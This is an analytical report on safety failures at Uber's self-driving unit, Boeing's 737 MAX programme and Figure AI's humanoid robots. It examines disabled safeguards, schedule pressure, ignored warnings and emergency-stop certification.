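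The car recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check whether the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when the second began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. It would not brake hard only to reduce the force of the impact. Vasquez therefore got her first alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

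Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. In a November 2017 email seen by the news site Business Insider, engineers argued that emergency manoeuvres were dangerous if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. They had grounds for concern, since 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents that Uber recorded in self-driving mode before Tempe were rear-end crashes in which another vehicle hit the test car. But this risk justifies the delay only if the operator is watching the road.

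A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that even without the delay, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within Uber's limit on how quickly braking force could build, would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, the calculated impact speed falls to about 23 mph, which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

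### The safeguards Uber had switched off or left idle

The Volvo came from the factory with a collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians. Uber disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Uber and Volvo explained that the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the Volvo's brake unit could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

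Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them, mostly because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. The Tempe car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function could help. However, when the British test body Thatcham Research drove a real XC90 at the Tempe car's speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle, it either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

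In the simulation, the collision warning sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. The NTSB's braking figures imply that a driver who braked hard 2.0 seconds before impact could still have stopped in time, so the warning would have left about half a second to react. That is very little time for someone looking at a phone, though a slower reaction could still have reduced the impact speed.

Uber's technical objections to keeping both Volvo functions on were real, but they could be resolved with engineering time. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority. Both functions were running when it resumed testing nine months later.

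Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person sat behind the wheel to drive if needed, and another sat in the passenger seat to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording simpler and gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it put more cars on the road. Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change let the same two drivers cover twice as many miles.

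An Uber spokesperson told CityLab (2018) that the second person had never been responsible for keeping the car safe, and that staff could annotate the logs after the car returned. Ryan Kelley, a former operator, disagreed. He said his co-pilots used to watch the pavements for people about to step out, and that having them there helped him stay alert. Uber had dismissed Kelley over a stop-sign violation that he disputed, so he had reason to be critical, but the NTSB largely agreed with him. It accepted that the tablet made recording easier but found that one person now had more to do and sometimes had to look away from the road. Vasquez had not used the tablet for 19 minutes before the crash, so the extra work did not distract her that night, but a colleague in the next seat would probably have noticed the television show.

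The camera pointed at Vasquez was recording, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos. They checked mainly after someone had reported a possible violation, and Uber could not document how often. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. Given how rarely supervisors checked, 18 was a sizeable number for a workforce of about 400, and it could have been a reason to check more often. Investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

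On the night of the crash, the operator looked down towards her phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap. A supervisor who watched a few minutes of the recording would almost certainly have seen the problem. Uber gave no technical reason for not watching the videos, and reviewing a sample from each operator would have required only staff time.

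Each of these choices looks tolerable if the other safeguards work. Engineers could limit automatic braking because an operator would step in, and managers could halve the crew because the remaining operator's main duty was to watch the road. But almost nobody checked whether she was watching it. Rasmussen described this kind of drift. An engineer at Uber told Business Insider that one team would not know when another had disabled a feature.

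### Pressure to show progress

Dara Khosrowshahi, who became Uber's chief executive in August 2017, had considered closing its self-driving unit, according to Matousek in *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*, which summarises reporting by the New York Times. Khosrowshahi planned a test ride for April 2018, and staff were anxious to impress him. Morris (2018), in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reports that Uber hoped to launch a driverless taxi service in Arizona by December 2018.

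As a result, the fleet drove much more. It had covered one million miles by September 2017 and more than three million by the time of the crash. Matousek links the switch to a single operator with an effort to get the service ready "as quickly as possible". Some employees warned managers that one person might lose track of the surroundings over long periods.

The schedule may also explain why the brakes were held back, but this is less certain. Business Insider reports that in November 2017 a product team asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride at a big demonstration planned for the end of 2018. Two days later, engineers sent the email that turned off emergency manoeuvres. They later restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but not its hard braking. The timing suggests a link, and one employee pointed out that gentler responses would also make the ride smoother. But the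 engineers gave safety as the reason in their email, and Business Insider's sources were anonymous insiders who described a unit full of infighting. Both motives may have played a part, since the same change reduced needless hard braking and made passengers more comfortable.

The evidence on bonuses is firmer because Uber confirmed part of the claim. Former staff said the unit paid some employees for reaching milestones quickly. Uber acknowledged in its safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". It told Business Insider that only a few people had received milestone bonuses and that it had since abolished the bonuses.

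At the time, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per operator intervention. Yet a former operator told CityLab that on the Tempe loop an hour or two could pass without an intervention. Uber's fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times, and Vasquez had completed it 73 times in self-driving mode. On familiar roads, the software was reliable enough that an operator might stop watching, even though it still needed supervision.

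### Robbie Miller's email

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, sent an email warning that the programme was unsafe. The email was 890 words long, according to Corbett (2018) in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. Gizmodo reports that he sent it to unit head Eric Meyhofer, software head Jon Thomason, and five other executives and lawyers. The Information, a technology news site, published it that December.

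Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). Smart Cities Dive reports that he blamed both the operators' behaviour and the technology, and said that Uber had failed to investigate several incidents promptly, including one in which a car drove along a pavement. He also proposed putting a second person back in every car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

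Miller's figures are hard to match with Uber's official count. A damaged car nearly every other day means about 14 in February alone, but the records Uber gave the NTSB list 37 crashes and incidents in 18 months. The official count covers only cars in self-driving mode, so Miller may have included scrapes that happened while people were driving. If so, executives who relied on the official count would have missed much of what worried him.

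No public evidence shows that Uber acted on the email before the crash. Miller left for another job that same month. Futurism's *Whistleblower* says that executives appeared to have ignored the warning. Business Insider describes what may be the same email, which it attributes to a lead safety driver, and says that Meyhofer had no chance to act on it in time. In the five days between the email and the crash, Uber could not have retrained its workforce or redesigned its testing programme, but it could have paused testing or had supervisors watch some of the recordings. Employees had already been raising the problem of lone operators since about October. Uber put a second person back in the cars nine months after Herzberg's death.

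### Who was responsible

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three contributing failures by Uber:

- inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks;
- ineffective oversight of operators;
- no adequate means of keeping operators from growing complacent about the automation.

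The NTSB attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The head of operations handled safety as an extra duty and had no experience in the field. The same manager was responsible for running the tests and judging their risks, so safety oversight was not independent. Uber also applied its drug-testing policy only sporadically and did not test Vasquez even after the crash, though the NTSB found no sign that drugs played a part in her driving.

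Two factors outside the company also contributed to the crash. Herzberg, who had a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, crossed in front of the approaching car where there was no crosswalk. Arizona's transport department also did too little to oversee testing. The state did not require companies to apply before testing with a person in the car.

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars using its reports in civil suits for damages. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

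She was therefore the only person to face criminal punishment, although she had no say over how the braking system was set up, how many people were in the crew or how recordings were reviewed. She did choose to use her phone, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the legal outcome alone would have taught a manager little about the risk of removing safeguards.

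### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona suspended its permission a week later. When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber limited it to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had changed the car, the crew and the organisation:

- The software no longer delayed emergency braking. It also braked to soften a collision it could not prevent, kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere.
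- Two people rode in each car, and nobody could spend more than four hours of a shift in the driver's seat.
- A new camera system sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.
- A new safety department, separate from the development and testing teams, took over operator training, and any employee could ask for testing to stop.

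Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its September 2018 software, which recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The company also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. That result came from driving at no more than 25 mph, so it does not show that the engineers were wrong to worry about false alarms at 45 mph.

The NTSB thought that the organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit. Uber expected to finish its new safety management system in 2024, but in December 2020 it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving company. This left little time to test the reforms under another tight deadline.

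### Taking the safety operator out of robotaxis

Companies that run robotaxis eventually want to remove the safety operator, since a taxi with a paid operator saves no wages. Doing so need not repeat Uber's mistake, because an operator sometimes adds little protection, as the Tempe crash showed, and a car that drives well enough alone does not need one. Before removing the operator, a company needs to know how many collisions its operators have been preventing. It can estimate this by simulating what each car would have done if the operator had not taken over.

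In late 2017, Waymo, which shares a parent company with Google, began running some test cars near Phoenix with nobody in the driver's seat. Matousek reports that Waymo's cars in California averaged more than 5,500 miles per intervention that year, while Uber was struggling to reach 13. Such rates are a rough guide at best, because a company that rewards high rates also discourages its operators from taking over. Waymo published a description of its safety methods in October 2017 but didn't release detailed crash data until October 2020, the month it opened its driverless service to the public.

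Those data covered 6.1 million miles and 47 collisions, of which 29 were simulated. In the simulated cases, an operator had taken over, and Waymo calculated that there would otherwise have been a collision. It judged that none of the 47 was likely to cause life-threatening injuries. This is the right kind of evidence, though Waymo ran the simulations itself and published them three years after it began removing operators. The miles were also too few to estimate the death rate reliably, since American roads have roughly one death every 80 million miles.

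Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car, and in January 2026 began offering some rides without one. Its Cybercab has no steering wheel for a monitor to grab. Tesla does not appear to have published a comparable estimate of the collisions its monitors prevented, but it does publish safety data for FSD in customers' cars. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026) reports that Tesla claims these cars have nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Every collision that the cars' drivers prevent makes the software look safer, so the figure does not measure how safe the software is without supervision.

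Remote staff at Waymo and most other operators advise the car's software, which keeps control, whereas Tesla's can drive the car themselves. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes two crashes in Austin that happened while remote staff were driving. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a car up a kerb and into a metal fence, and in January 2026 another hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. Both cars had a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. These details became public only in 2026, because Tesla had previously asked NHTSA to redact parts of its crash reports as confidential.

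In July 2026 Tesla filed four more crash reports, one classed as a remote-operator collision, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*. By November, Motorhead had found five interventions by remote operators in the latest reports. Remote driving can free a stuck car, but it is a poor substitute for a safety operator in an emergency. At Tempe the car identified the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. In that time, a remote operator would have had to notice the danger, understand it and send a command over a mobile network.

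CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that the robotaxis had 14 crashes in the city between their launch and early 2026, two of which caused minor injuries. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, calculates from the reports available in November 2026 that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven. These counts include minor contacts and do not show who was at fault.

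Waymo's cars have also crashed, and in 2025 the company recalled more than 1,200 of them because faulty software let them drive into chains, gates and other barriers. In January 2026 one hit a child who ran out from behind a parked car in Santa Monica, California. CBS News reports that the child had minor injuries and that, according to Waymo, the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. But Waymo has a much longer record than Tesla of driving without anyone at the wheel. In 2025 it reported that in 56.7 million such miles its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities. Tesla would need millions of miles without a monitor before anyone could make a similar comparison for its robotaxis.

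## Boeing's 737 MAX and the airspeed check that was turned down

Boeing's 737 MAX airliner relies on conventional automation, not AI, but it is unusually well documented. After two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure collected an estimated 600,000 pages from Boeing, airlines and others, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft as safe to fly. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report is harsh on Boeing, but it quotes many emails and engineering documents that predate the crashes. These documents cover two diagnostic systems: synthetic airspeed, which managers turned down, and an alert for conflicting sensors, which Boeing knowingly left broken on most of the fleet.

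### How one sensor could push the nose down

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions close to a stall. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack is high, MCAS pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

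Each MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one per flight, alternating between them. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS would push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing had already built a more cautious MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the stick.

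The first MCAS design for the MAX was also milder. It worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's hazard assessment did not rate an unwanted MCAS activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It assumed pilots would react quickly, much as Uber's engineers relied on the safety operator. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had found that a slow reaction could be "catastrophic". Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. A few hours after executives approved the 2016 redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight manual, and the FAA agreed. Investigators found no evidence that he knew about the redesign.

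On 28 October 2018 mechanics in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a Lion Air MAX with a refurbished angle sensor that was wrong by 21 degrees. MCAS activated on the next flight, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit reportedly told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported a problem but did not record that the crew had cut the motor's power. The next day the same aircraft, flown by a different crew, crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 false angle data triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157.

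### What synthetic airspeed does

Aircraft normally measure airspeed from the air pressure in small tubes on the nose. Synthetic airspeed is instead calculated from satellite measurements of speed over the ground, the last known wind, the direction the aircraft is pointing and its angle of attack. If an aircraft in level flight covers the ground at 250 knots against a 20-knot headwind, its airspeed should be about 270 knots. A reading of 180 would reveal a fault, and the pilots could fly by the calculated figure instead.

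Because the synthetic airspeed calculation uses the angle of attack, it can also help detect a faulty angle sensor. On Boeing's 787, which had synthetic airspeed as standard, the system was developed from monitors that detect false angle readings and keep other systems from using them.

In March 2014 Boeing engineers proposed eight design changes to prevent accidents in which pilots lose control. Such accidents had killed 1,573 people in Boeing aircraft or on the ground between 2002 and 2011. One proposal was to add synthetic airspeed to the 737, including the MAX, at the next suitable software update. The engineers noted that the 737 was the only Boeing model on which pilots could not replace false air data on a display with correct data. False data could also set off warnings that the crew could not silence.

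### Ewbank's complaint

Curtis Ewbank worked on the MAX's cockpit alerts and studied past accidents. He left Boeing in 2015, later returned, and filed an internal ethics complaint after the second crash. In October 2019, HeraldNet published the Seattle Times story that revealed the complaint. Ewbank wrote that managers twice rejected synthetic airspeed because of its cost and possible effect on pilot training, and that Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, rejected it a third time, citing the same reasons. The new air-data computer Boeing had chosen for the MAX could already calculate synthetic airspeed, according to Ewbank, but managers removed the feature from the upgrade.

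An earlier Boeing email independently documents the training objection. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to move to the MAX with Level B training, which requires no simulator time. In the email, sent in February 2013, a Boeing technical pilot warned that synthetic airspeed as a standard feature would "likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training" because it would drastically change an emergency checklist. The email is better evidence than the complaint because the pilot was arguing against the system years before anyone had died.

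The evidence on cost is weaker, and Ewbank gave no figure. An anonymous former senior Boeing employee confirmed that executives had considered the system but found it too complicated for a 1960s design on a tight schedule. The former employee also thought Ewbank overestimated its effect on the 737, which has fewer sensors than the 787. That is a reasonable engineering objection, and according to the 2013 emails, the 737's version would have to differ from the 787's.

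Ewbank also recalled a manager telling him that Boeing made changes only after fatal accidents. A long list of incidents in which 737s had received unreliable air data did not persuade the manager, a response that resembles the normalisation of deviance at NASA. Boeing did accept another of the eight proposals, a warning that tells pilots which way to roll when the aircraft banks too steeply. The warning compares two sources of data and stays silent if they disagree. At about the same time, Boeing's engineers left this kind of check out of MCAS, even though MCAS, unlike a warning, could move the aircraft.

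Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, told House investigators that he had not heard of the synthetic airspeed proposal until the press reported it. He said Boeing sometimes turned down changes because of schedule or cost, "or frankly, functionality that wasn't required". Teal defended the programme more generally, saying Boeing had followed its process and believed the aircraft was safe. Ewbank did not respond to NPR's request for comment (Schaper, 2019). Gizmodo, citing the New York Times, reported that Boeing gave his complaint to the Justice Department as part of a criminal investigation into the MAX.

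### The clock in the conference room

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. In the conference room where senior managers reviewed the programme, Leverkuhn had clocks installed that counted down to the aircraft's first power-up and first flight. He described them to the House Committee as "an excitement generator", but also said that one of the programme's mantras was "the value of a day".

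The credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that Boeing made $12 million to $15 million on each MAX. At the peak rate of 52 aircraft a month, that is roughly $21 million to $26 million a day. A delay would only postpone most of this profit, but some customers might buy from Airbus instead. Boeing also gave Teal restricted shares after the first flight in January 2016, partly for keeping the programme on schedule. There is no evidence that the prospect of a bonus affected his decision on synthetic airspeed, but he was not an independent safety authority.

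Some of the people who were supposed to check Boeing's work felt pressure too. The FAA lets certain Boeing employees act on its behalf when it certifies an aircraft. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the respondents in this role said they had experienced "undue influence".

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that assembled the MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted staff were bypassing procedures, and he asked him to halt the line. Pierson testified that when he said the military would stop in such conditions, the programme head replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. The faulty Lion Air sensor came from a repair company, not the factory, so the conditions Pierson described do not explain that crash, but they show that the pressure continued after the design was finished.

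The wish to avoid simulator training affected even small features. According to Ewbank, when engineers moved the wing flap gauge onto a new digital display, they considered a modern strip-shaped design that would have made some faults easier to spot. They reproduced the old round dial instead so that pilots would have nothing new to learn.

In January 2020 Boeing recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot, and so lost the advantage it had been protecting. The same month, it estimated the cost of the crashes at about $19 billion. By the break-even rule, a monitor with a 1% chance of preventing a loss of that size would have been worth $190 million. But managers in 2014 did not know how large the loss would be, and they may have thought the chance of any crash was far below 1%.

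### Whether it would have prevented the crashes

Ewbank wrote in his complaint that nobody could be certain synthetic airspeed would have prevented the crashes. By June 2020, when he wrote to the Senate, he believed it might have prevented both, according to HeraldNet's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max*.

A backup speed on a screen could have given the pilots a clue, but it would not have stopped MCAS from pushing the nose down. The House Committee suggests that the loss of the calculated speed might have helped the Lion Air crew work out that an angle-of-attack sensor had failed. The Ethiopian crew had already diagnosed the problem correctly and still crashed, so another clue would probably have made little difference to them.

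If Boeing had put monitors like those behind the 787's system on the MAX and let them block false data before it reached MCAS, the software might never have activated. That would have required connecting the monitors to MCAS, which was not the purpose of the airspeed proposal.

A much simpler check than synthetic airspeed would probably have been enough. One sensor was wrong by 21 degrees, so software that compared the two sensors could have detected the conflict and switched MCAS off. After the crashes, Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. A third source of data helps identify which sensor is wrong, but MCAS can shut down whenever the two disagree, without identifying the faulty one. The case for synthetic airspeed therefore rests more on giving pilots reliable information than on fixing MCAS.

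### The alert that Boeing knew was broken

The 737 MAX was supposed to warn pilots when the readings from its two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This warning, called the angle-of-attack disagree alert, had been standard on new 737s since 2006, but it did not work on over 80% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash.

Nobody at Boeing decided to remove the alert. Boeing first told its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, to make the alert work only on aircraft with an optional dial, the angle-of-attack indicator. During 2014 it changed the instructions so that the alert would work on every aircraft. In 2015 Collins fixed an unrelated fault in a way that made the alert depend on the dial again. Boeing tested the fix that July and accepted it without noticing the side effect.

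Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service. An internal review concluded that the missing alert did not make the aircraft unsafe, and Boeing put off the repair until 2020, when it expected to introduce a larger model, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee who acted for the FAA agreed. In October an employee wrote that pilots should get a bulletin about "what they may be missing". Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year after the discovery, the manual it supplied to Lion Air still showed a working alert. By the time of the Lion Air crash, about 200 aircraft were flying without one.

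Boeing waited because it considered the alert supplementary information that did not call for any specific action from pilots. The FAA also concluded that the alert's absence was not an unsafe condition, but said every MAX had to have a working alert because it was part of the approved design. Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert left the crew less aware of what was happening.

The alert might have been most useful the day before the crash. The sensor's 21-degree error was more than twice the alert's threshold, so a working alert should have come on during the flight to Jakarta. If the captain had reported it, mechanics would have had a direct reason to inspect the sensor before the aircraft flew again. Boeing's argument about pilot action assumed that pilots would diagnose a fault in seconds, but an inspection on the ground did not depend on that.

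Boeing could have made the repair in much less than three years. It sent Collins new requirements on 14 November 2018, and the FAA certified the corrected software 103 days later, on 25 February 2019. If Boeing had moved as fast in August 2017, airlines could have had the update before the end of that year. Boeing publicly blamed its supplier, but its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told Congress in October 2019, "We made a mistake."

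### The angle check that Congress required

In December 2022 Congress let Boeing seek certification for the last two MAX models, the 7 and the 10, without modernising their cockpit alerting system. In exchange, according to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, it required two improvements across the MAX fleet at Boeing's expense: a third source of angle-of-attack data and a switch to silence false stall and overspeed warnings.

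Boeing calls the new source the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Like synthetic airspeed, it calculates a value from other data to check the physical sensors. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) promotes it as a way to reduce false air data and greatly simplify the long checklist that pilots now follow when an angle sensor fails. In 2013, having to change a checklist was an argument against synthetic airspeed. By 2026, pilots already had to train in simulators, so Boeing had much less reason to keep the old procedures.

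Congress tied the deadlines to the certification of the MAX 10. One year after certification, the FAA may no longer issue an original airworthiness certificate to a MAX without the improvements, and after three years no MAX may fly without them (Federal Register, 2025). But the law set no date for certifying the MAX 10, and the model was years late. Boeing had planned to start delivering it in 2020, and later in 2023, according to tv3.lt's *Po metų vėlavimų*, a Lithuanian news report. If the FAA had certified it in 2023, the whole fleet would have needed the improvements by 2026.

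Each year of delay increased the number of aircraft to retrofit. Airlines had received 387 MAX aircraft when regulators grounded the model in March 2019. By August 2026, about 2,300 were in service worldwide, including 823 in the US (Jain, 2026, *FAA orders inspections of more than 470 Boeing 737 Max jets*). At a hypothetical price of $100,000 per aircraft, upgrading 2,300 would cost $230 million, or little more than 1% of the $19 billion that Boeing attributed to the crashes. Airlines may also lose flying time during the upgrades.

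Boeing finished the planned certification flights for the MAX 10, including tests of the new system, in July 2026 (Boeing, *737-10 completes final certification flight*, 2026). The FAA certified the aircraft on 20 October. According to Ryan's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (2026), the resulting deadlines are October 2027 for newly certificated aircraft and October 2029 for the existing fleet. At the 47 aircraft a month that the FAA now allows, Boeing could build about 560 more in the year before the first deadline, and any built without the system will also need the retrofit. The retrofit deadline is more than 15 years after Boeing's engineers recommended synthetic airspeed.

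## The emergency stop dispute at Figure AI

Figure AI, a California company founded in 2022, builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel led product safety there for almost 11 months, until Figure dismissed him in September 2025. He sued in federal court that November, alleging that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

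There is far less public evidence here than in Boeing's case, because nearly everything known about events inside Figure comes from Gruendel's complaint, and his lawyers chose what to quote. The many news outlets that repeated the allegations all relied on that same document.

### What Gruendel alleges

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* gives the fullest press account. Gruendel says that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing the robots' risks. Chief executive Brett Adcock and chief engineer Kyle Edelberg approved his safety plan but allegedly told him they disliked written product requirements. In early 2025 Adcock allegedly asked what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says he wrote a second plan and held a meeting about it, but Adcock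 skipped the meeting and did not respond to a shorter version Gruendel sent him afterward.

In July 2025 Gruendel tested how hard the company's Figure 02 robot could hit. According to the complaint, the robot moved at "super-human speed" and struck with twenty times the force that causes pain. By his calculation, this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. He says he warned Adcock, who did not reply, and then urged Edelberg to move staff away from the robots.

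Gruendel also alleges that Figure had no system for tracking its near misses. In one, a robot allegedly malfunctioned and punched a stainless-steel refrigerator, leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep and narrowly missing an employee standing beside it. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post based on the complaint, adds that a robot came within two feet of kicking someone in the head. None of the accounts describes an injury. When nobody has been hurt yet, near misses are the best evidence of how likely an injury is, so a company that doesn't track them cannot estimate the probability in the break-even rule.

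The accounts of the emergency stop differ slightly. Gizmodo reports that Gruendel pushed for a stop button to protect staff who worked near the robots, and that Figure seemed to cooperate before more or less abandoning the effort. Kalil describes a cancelled certification and says staff lacked "reliable" stop controls. Both accounts could be true if the robots had some means of stopping that nobody had shown to be dependable. Figure also allegedly removed a physical safety feature because an engineer "did not like the aesthetic". The law firm DDG says in *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025) that the safety team had not approved the removal.

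The allegation about investors is the most serious for the company's finances. Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025) reports that Figure had asked Gruendel to present a safety plan to two prospective investors, both of whom went on to fund the company. The complaint alleges that Figure "gutted" the plan in the same month that the funding round closed, and that Gruendel warned this "could be interpreted as fraudulent". The round valued Figure at $39 billion, 15 times its value in early 2024. If the allegation is true, Figure used the safety plan to help raise money, then cut it once the money had arrived. But companies revise plans for honest reasons too, and a fraud claim would depend largely on what executives intended when they showed this one to investors.

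### Figure's reply

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were "falsehoods" it would discredit in court, as Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*

Some of the alleged details count against that explanation. Gruendel says he received a $10,000 raise and written praise the day after the impact test. He says the executive who had praised him dismissed him on 2 September, citing a "change in business direction" rather than poor performance. But employers sometimes give a gentler reason in person than they later give in public, and an employee's standing can fall within a month.

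In a LinkedIn post on 30 June 2025, Gruendel praised Figure's "safety-forward approach", which helps the company's side a little. But the post was about the robot's battery, and he wrote it before the impact tests.

Gruendel is seeking lost pay and punitive damages under California's whistleblower protections. Figure had not filed a response when Kalil wrote about the case. AllMind's *Meet Figure AI*, an automated summary of a CNBC profile from March 2026, describes the suit as still pending. A former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has since sued over a similar dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026).

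### How hard a robot may hit someone

The usual reference for pain thresholds is ISO/TS 15066, ISO's 2016 specification for industrial robots that share space with people. *The Perils of Accelerationism*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, says that Gruendel used it. ChatGPT wrote that summary of the complaint, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible.

The specification sets limits for each part of the body, based on the pressure at which pain begins. For the chest, it allows 140 newtons (about the weight of 14 kg) when a robot squeezes a person against something, and 280 newtons for a brief blow. It allows no blow to the skull or face.

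To calculate the force of a brief blow, the specification treats the body as a spring. The energy of the moving arm, ½μv², compresses the spring until it stores F²/2k, which gives

F = v × √(μk)

Here F is the peak force, v is the speed of the blow, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the masses of the robot's moving parts and the body part. When an arm with an effective mass of 4 kg hits a chest, μ is 3.6 kg and k is 25,000 newtons per metre, based on the specification's values. The peak force reaches the 280-newton limit at about 0.9 metres per second, a slow walking pace.

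Force rises in proportion to speed, so a robot that hits twenty times too hard would have to move at one-twentieth of the speed to comply, which would make it too slow for most jobs. However, the test may have measured the robot at its top speed rather than its normal working speed. The same blow also produces a much higher reading against a stiff target, such as a steel plate, than against a padded one. Gruendel's figures are therefore hard to interpret without details of the test, which could emerge at trial.

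### What certifying a stop involves

An emergency stop must override the machine's other functions, so an assessor has to examine everything between the button and the motors, including the wiring or radio link, the electronics that process the signal and the circuits that cut the power. The whole chain must have fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation.

Engineers calculate the failure rate from data on each component, because measuring it by repeatedly pressing the button in a laboratory would take too long. Even with no failures, a test would need about a million hours of operation, or 114 years for one robot, to give 95% confidence. Engineers usually duplicate the critical parts so that a single fault cannot disable the stop, and add self-tests to detect a failed part before its duplicate fails too. Then they deliberately introduce faults, such as a cut wire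 or a jammed switch, and check that the machine still stops. An outside laboratory may review the design, calculations and test results before issuing a certificate.

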